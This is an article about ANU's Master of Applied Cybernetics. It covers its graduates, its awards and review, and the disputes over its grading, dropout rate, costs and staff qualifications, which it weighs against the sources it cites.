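Ruster started a PhD at the School in 2021 and studied how entrepreneurial organisations can develop AI responsibly. She chose these organisations because the principles they set early can influence how their products grow, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026). She is now also an adjunct research fellow, according to the University of Notre Dame Australia's *Dr Lorenn Ruster*.

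She and Ned Cooper, who had both taken the master's degree, became the School's first two PhD graduates in cybernetics early in 2026. Cooper had worked in technology infrastructure and human rights law. Cooper's thesis was titled *Re-imagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development*. Cooper spent part of the PhD at Google, working on speech and language technology, and then took a postdoctoral post at Cornell University to study AI governance and how people interact with AI, with a focus on mental health.

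Reid also went on to a PhD. Her subject is accents and technology, which is quite different from SenseBreast, although both projects involve what a machine misses about a person. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2025) reported that she was close to finishing.

Six of the 16 students in the first cohort went on to a PhD. That is a high proportion for a degree meant to train practitioners, but it makes sense because the Institute had recruited these students to help invent a field, which would need researchers. There is no comparable count for later cohorts.

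### Government, community work and the arts

Jake Blight, who took the degree in 2021, holds the most senior public role among the documented cases. By November 2024 he was Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews the country's national security laws. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetic Alumni Reunite in the Classroom* (2024) describes a reunion where he told other graduates that he used the degree in this work by looking for feedback loops and asking "who or what" was missing from a conversation. He was then reviewing powers to disrupt data under Australia's surveillance laws.

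The degree may well have changed how Blight does the job, but it is hard to credit it with his seniority. According to his ANU School of Cybernetics student profile, he had already been general counsel at three government agencies and acting head of another. The same problem applies to any degree that selects people for their past achievements, because many of them would probably have done well anyway.

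Michelle Jasper, who graduated in 2022, founded and led the Gandaywarra Innovation Hub in ANU's First Nations Portfolio. In ANU's *Reimagining cybernetics for the future* (2022), she said she hoped to use her perspective as a Māori woman and a cybernetic practitioner to design more inclusive systems.

Other graduates have worked in science communication and the arts. The ANU School of Cybernetics reported in September 2025 that Alison Kershaw, from the first cohort, had won a National Science Week award as an "unsung hero" of science communication. The School published a notice of Kershaw's death in October 2026. Eryk Salvaggio, whose student portfolio is online, has written about why people still need human literacy as they learn about AI. Jacob Choi appeared in the ABC television series *First Generation*, according to the School.

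The School also said that graduates at its 2024 reunion came from government, technology development, consulting, research and executive strategy. After a lunch in January 2026, the ANU School of Cybernetics' *The Next Chapter for our Alumni* (2026) referred to the "many paths" graduates were taking across different sectors. Neither account includes the number of graduates who work in each field, hold senior posts, or held such posts before they enrolled.

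### How graduates describe the year

In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How the ANU Master of Applied Cybernetics shifted the way I thought* (2022), a graduate describes working every day with ten other students on prototypes that addressed e-waste, carbon emissions, over-policing, bias in facial recognition and gender violence. In earlier degrees, the graduate had sat in large lecture halls and crammed for three-hour exams. The graduate wrote that building the technology "was not the hard bit" and that using cybernetic principles to question established approaches was harder.

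Kate Tollenaar, an Australian Army officer from the 2021 cohort, similarly said that cybernetics provides "so many tools and techniques" for solving complex problems with technology, according to the ANU College of Systems and Society.

Students and graduates also described difficulties. Jasper said in her ANU interview that juggling work, study and family life had been a challenge. She valued being in a group with very different views, which she described with Genevieve Bell's phrase "productive discomfort". The first cohort remembered frustrations, late nights of coding and last-minute repairs. Jax NiCarthaigh (2025) wrote in *42. Integrations*, a newsletter from the end of that year's classes, that a long silence about the course came from being "deeply immersed in it". NiCarthaigh still had assessments and work for an industry partner to finish.

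These complaints are mild, and most come from accounts the university chose to publish. A graduate who regretted the year would have little reason to write for the School's website. The least informative praise comes from a past student whom the ANU School of Cybernetics quoted anonymously in 2024 as saying the degree had "changed my career path". The School gave no name or job, so readers can't check what changed.

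A survey of every graduate would be more useful, but it is unclear whether one exists. Postgrad Australia's *Master of Applied Cybernetics Advanced* gives figures for graduate satisfaction and employment, but they cover all of ANU's computing and information systems courses. The cybernetics degree has at most 20 students a year, so its results could be much better or worse than the average without noticeably changing it.

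## How has the degree been praised and criticised?

The degree was shortlisted for a national teaching award in 2020 but did not win. Most of the criticism came in 2025 and 2026. Much of it rests on internal ANU data that a whistleblower gave to one journalist, Julie Hare, a former education editor of the *Australian Financial Review* (AFR), and on confidential financial documents that she saw.

### Awards and the 2025 review

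In 2020, judges shortlisted the degree in the "Learning Experience" category of the Higher Education Awards run by the Australian Financial Review (AFR), a national business newspaper, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *3Ai’s shortlisting in the AFR Higher Education Awards reinforces our commitment*. The Australian Catholic University, which also had entries on the shortlist, reported a record 156 submissions, with 23 institutions shortlisted across all categories.

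The prize went to a University of Wollongong program that helped staff move their teaching online during the pandemic, according to the university's *UOW wins AFR Higher Education Award for Learning Experience*. Wollongong had trained more than 1,700 staff in two weeks. Responses to COVID-19 dominated many of the categories that year, which probably disadvantaged a degree built around 16 people learning in one room. The School reported only the judges' general praise for the year's submissions, so it is unclear what they liked about the degree.

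The degree also has a nomination entry on the website of Falling Walls, a Berlin organisation that runs an international competition for research and new ideas. ANU wrote the text, and the entry shows no prize or comment from a judge. Even a place among the finalists would be modest evidence of quality, because one round had more than 600 finalists from just over 900 nominations.

In June 2025, the School was a finalist in the Research and Education category of the AFR's first AI awards, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *AFR AI Awards Finalist* (2025). Its entry covered the master's degree, PhDs, partnerships and short courses that had reached over 1,000 professionals. The School's review of the year, published that December, called it a finalist and mentioned no win.

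The 2025 review of the degree should count for more than any of these, because the reviewers had to look at the teaching. ANU reaccredited the degree for another five years. Australian universities accredit their own degrees, so the national regulator did not make this decision. The ANU School of Cybernetics quotes notes from the review that call the course "absolutely exemplary" and say more universities "ought to be teaching this". The School does not name the reviewers or report any criticism they made.

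Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Higher Education Standards Framework (Threshold Standards) 2021* (2021), a university may reaccredit a course only after competent academic scrutiny independent of the staff who design, teach and assess it. Comprehensive reviews must also cover how students are assessed and how much they achieve. If ANU followed these rules, somebody outside the teaching team has looked at the marking, though there is no mention of this in the quoted notes.

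### Why are the grades so high?

Between 2019 and 2024, 91% of the grades the School awarded were high distinctions, 7% were distinctions and 2% were credits, according to the whistleblower's data. Nobody failed or received a bare pass. In 2019 all 16 students received high distinctions. Woroni, ANU's student newspaper, took these figures from Hare's reporting in the AFR. ANU later asked the newspaper to retract its article. In January 2026 Woroni amended the passages on scholarships, staff-to-student ratios and appointments, apologised for errors in them, and kept the grade figures.

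In the reply Woroni printed, ANU did not dispute the numbers but said that small cohorts like this one "often have higher grades".

Small numbers alone are a poor explanation, because a class of 16 can have an unusually bad year as easily as a good one, and over six years the two should roughly cancel out. ANU may have meant that students in a small class get more help and produce better work. That is plausible, and the university could test it by publishing the grades from its other small master's courses.

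Selective entry is a better explanation. About one in eleven applicants joined the first cohort, and people with long careers, studying full-time on a scholarship, are unlikely to hand in much poor work. But many students start the degree without having written code, so an experienced lawyer might write an excellent essay but build a mediocre robot. Selection alone should therefore produce a wider spread of marks than this, at least in the Build course.

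Lenient marking would explain the narrow spread of grades, and so would marking that rewards effort and progress, as the smaller Build exercises partly do. Rewarding effort and progress can be a reasonable way to teach beginners, but a high distinction then means something different from what an employer would assume. If nine grades in ten are the same, they are also of very little use to a PhD selection panel.

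Woroni's own argument, that marks typically follow a bell curve, is weaker because the national standards require grades to reflect what students have attained, whatever their distribution. If all 16 students reach the top level, all 16 should get the top grade. The lack of fails is not conclusive either, since a struggling student may withdraw before the final mark.

External moderation could largely settle whether the School's marking is too generous. ANU could take 30 essays and prototype reports from several years, remove the names and marks, and send them to two academics elsewhere with the School's marking guide. If both gave mostly high distinctions, the students probably deserved their grades. If both gave mostly credits and distinctions, the School's marking was lenient. If the two disagreed widely, the criteria would be too vague to support any grade with confidence, which is a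 real risk in a field this new. Because the School describes the degree as the only one of its kind, the markers would have to come from neighbouring fields such as engineering, design or the social sciences.

The national standards require universities to regularly compare their grading in selected units with grading in comparable courses elsewhere. Neither ANU's published replies nor the School's account of the 2025 review includes the result of such a comparison.

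In *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, Julie Hare reports a more serious allegation from the whistleblower, who says he has found evidence that someone changed marks months after the School had posted them. She does not report how many marks changed, in which direction, or why. The allegation is unproven without the records, and universities sometimes change marks late for ordinary reasons, such as an appeal, an extension or a clerical error.

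The whistleblower had taken the grade figures to ANU's academic board in 2025. That August, Claire Fenwicke, the editor of the news site Region Canberra, made a freedom-of-information request for the board's communications about whether to investigate. Her public request, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (Fenwicke, 2025), also asked for staff and student numbers and the share of students on scholarships. ANU asked for an extension to 17 October, and Fenwicke agreed. On 5 November, ANU sent a notice of practical refusal, which an agency uses when it considers a request too large or too unclear to process as it stands. ANU received no reply within the 14 days allowed and treated the request as withdrawn, so the public still doesn't know what the board decided.

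### How many students dropped out?

Hare reports that 89 of the 121 people who had enrolled since 2019 had graduated, and calls this a 30% dropout rate. That figure is too high even by her own numbers, which leave 32 people, or 26%, without the degree.

Many of those 32 had probably not dropped out. The same article reports 15 students enrolled that semester and another eight who were active but not enrolled. If the 121 includes these 23, only nine people had left without graduating. That is 7% of everyone who enrolled, or 9% of the 98 who had either graduated or left.

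The wording favours this reading, because "the 121 people who enrolled since its inception" ought to include people who enrolled recently. The article doesn't confirm it, though. If the whistleblower had already removed current students from the total, all 32 would have left and the rate would be 26%. It is also unclear whether the eight inactive students came back. If none did, the number who left would rise from nine to 17, or 14% of the 121.

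Some of the students who left may also have taken the Graduate Certificate after one semester. A fair dropout rate would track each intake separately, for example by counting how many of the students who started in 2022 had finished by the end of 2024. Students who began four months ago should not count as dropouts, because they have not had time to graduate.

### What did the School cost?

According to the financial documents that Hare saw, the School had A$258,000 in revenue from fees, philanthropy and research in 2023, and about A$7 million in expenses. The documents also list 28.2 full-time equivalent students, counting two half-time students as one.

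The documents put expenses at A$237,000 a student, while revenue divided by 28.2 comes to about A$9,000 a student. The university therefore had to find about A$228,000 a student from elsewhere. Dividing A$7 million by 28.2 gives a higher expense figure, A$248,000 a student, because the A$7 million is rounded. The documents also give a margin of minus 2,494%, which implies expenses of about A$6.69 million, or A$237,000 a student.

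Hare compares this with two other ANU schools in the same year:

| School | Revenue | Expenses | Students | Surplus or shortfall per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | A$258,000 | about A$7 million | 28.2 | −A$228,000 |
| Music | A$3 million | A$6 million | 138 | −A$22,000 |
| Computing | A$60 million | A$35 million | about 1,700 | +A$15,000 |

Cybernetics had a shortfall of A$6.4 million, about twice Music's A$3 million. Per student, its shortfall was about ten times as large as Music's. Covering the A$6.4 million would take the surplus from roughly 430 computing students.

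These costs cover the whole School, which also does research, trains PhD students and runs short courses for public servants and companies. Dividing them by the number of students therefore does not give the cost of teaching the master's degree. The 28.2 students are more than one master's class, so they very likely included some PhD students. The documents, as Hare describes them, don't give the split between the master's and the School's other work. If, as an illustration, the master's accounted for half of the expenses and had 20 students, it would cost about A$167,000 per student.

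Hare does not list federal payments for Commonwealth Supported Places among the sources of income, so it is unclear whether the A$258,000 in revenue includes them. It is also unclear whether the expenses include scholarships. Hare acknowledges discrepancies in the calculations, which her sources put down mostly to rounding. One source said ANU had shared this tool with senior staff to show what each school made or lost, so managers saw the same figures.

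Even so, fees from a class of 20 would not cover the School's costs at any rate ANU now charges. If all 20 students paid the full international fee for 2027, they would bring in A$1.15 million, about a sixth of what the School spent in 2023. Twenty domestic students would bring in A$0.8 million.

A former senior academic told Hare that universities need profitable courses to support those that lose money but are academically or strategically important. ANU sets budgets by college, and Cybernetics shares a college with Computing. Computing's surplus comes largely from undergraduates and international students, and it has few postgraduates. The academic saw a potential case for subsidising Cybernetics if it attracted people from many disciplines and increased the number of master's or research students. The degree fits the first condition well, but the second is harder to meet because the master's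 class is small by design. Growth would have to come mainly from PhDs or other programs.

### Was the School spared from the cuts?

The cost became a public issue because Bell, by then vice-chancellor, was making cuts elsewhere at ANU. In October 2024, the university began Renew ANU, a program to reduce its annual operating budget by A$250 million, or 16.5% of its 2024 spending, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The university proposed cutting staff at the School of Music and redesigning the school, arguing that its one-to-one training was too expensive. It later dropped most of the plan, but dozens of music students had already left. Critics asked why Music had to change when the school that Bell had founded lost far more per student.

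ANU said in answer to a senator's question that Cybernetics had made the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, including a reduction of about 30% in headcount. College staff made a similar point to Woroni. The whistleblower's data partly support this. Between 2023 and September 2025, the School's professional staff fell from 20 full-time equivalent positions to eight, while its academic staff rose from 18 to 22, so the total fell by 21%, from 38 to 30. Both percentages could be right, because headcount and full-time equivalents are different measures and the two periods may not match.

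Computing lost 22 academic positions over the same period and kept all 23 of its professional staff, a fall of 19% overall. Cybernetics shrank by a similar proportion but lost only support staff, so it probably protected its teaching and reduced other support for students.

ANU made no formal change proposal for the college in 2025. Its *Change Proposals and Consultation* (2025) lists the college among seven areas that would find their own ways to meet financial goals. The colleges of law, business, and Asia and the Pacific were on the same list, which makes this look less like special treatment. The School could not have made much difference to the overall target of A$250 million, since its entire 2023 shortfall was under 3% of that amount.

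An ANU spokeswoman declined to tell Hare how many students had received scholarships or what these were worth, and said only in general terms that the money came from industry and university revenue. She also declined to give staff numbers, citing privacy. Hare counted 79 people on the School's website, but ANU said some of them were unpaid, and the total includes PhD students.

### Do the teachers need doctorates?

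Hare writes that six of the School's academics do not have PhDs. She says the national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), requires anyone who teaches a master's course to hold a doctorate, and that the School is breaking this rule.

Teachers of a master's degree do not always need a doctorate. Section 3.2.3 of the 2021 standards requires teachers to have a relevant qualification at least one level above the course they teach (a doctorate, for a master's degree), "or equivalent relevant academic or professional or practice-based experience and expertise". Under section 3.2.4, a practitioner who has neither may still teach a specialised part of a course if a qualified colleague guides and oversees the teaching. The standards are still in force, in a version updated in July 2026, according to the Federal Register of Legislation.

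So six teachers without PhDs do not amount to a breach. A degree that combines engineering with theatre, photography and policy has good reasons to hire practitioners. It is less clear how ANU decided that each person's experience was equivalent. TEQSA's *Guidance note* (2025) on staffing lists decisions that are not "transparent, consistent and appropriate" as a risk to compliance. TEQSA's older *Guidance note* on professional equivalence says that universities that rely on experience should have a policy and a procedure for approving it. ANU told Woroni that the School's appointments had followed all the relevant procedures, but in the reply that Woroni reported, it did not explain how it had judged equivalence in any particular case.

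The rule on teaching qualifications does not cover promotion. Hare's main example is a former press photographer with 27 years at *The Sydney Morning Herald*, who became the degree's convenor in 2020 and a full professor in 2024 without finishing a university degree. A professor from the Australian Association of University Professors told the AFR, in comments that Woroni repeated, that professors are generally expected to have some combination of substantial research, teaching, postgraduate supervision and standing among academics. That usually takes about 15 years. A long career in photography could well equip someone to teach students how images and cameras work, but it is much weaker evidence that they are qualified for a research professorship.

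Hare mentions Bell's suspension in January 2026 over alleged misconduct in this promotion, but not the outcome. According to Future Campus' *The Week That Was*, an independent investigation found on 25 March 2026 that the three allegations were not substantiated, and ANU reinstated Bell the next day.

Critics have also questioned the School's academic range. Hare writes that only a handful of its academics have qualifications in engineering, computing or mathematics, and that its version of cybernetics draws heavily on art, literature and Indigenous knowledge. She accepts that many staff have substantial research careers. The School chose this mix deliberately, but the 3A Institute also promised a new branch of engineering, and a shortage of engineers would limit how much staff could help students who wanted to make a prototype reliable enough for use. Woroni adds that the School produces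 little research, but gives no publication count or comparison with schools of a similar size.

Woroni also compares the School's 28 academics with its 15 PhD students and concludes that it has one of the highest staff-to-student ratios on campus. This leaves out the master's students, for whom most of the teaching is intended. Adding a full class of 20 would give 35 students, or 1.25 for each academic, which is still very few.

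### The regulator steps in

In September 2026 TEQSA placed conditions on ANU's registration as a university after a 14-month compliance assessment. The conditions will stay on its record for three years, according to Times Higher Education's *Conditions placed on Australian National University registration* (2026). They concern the governance and finances of the whole university. Future Campus' *TEQSA Takes The Reins At ANU* (2026) describes no finding about the School's grades, its staff or the master's degree.

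The decision could still affect the degree through its budget. ANU has two years to complete a program that includes a plan to make its finances sustainable, and the plan must cover its academic units. The audit office had found that government grants and student fees had not covered the university's expenses since 2018. By July 2026, management had given up on balancing that year's budget. This shortfall increases the risk to a school that depends on money from the rest of the university.
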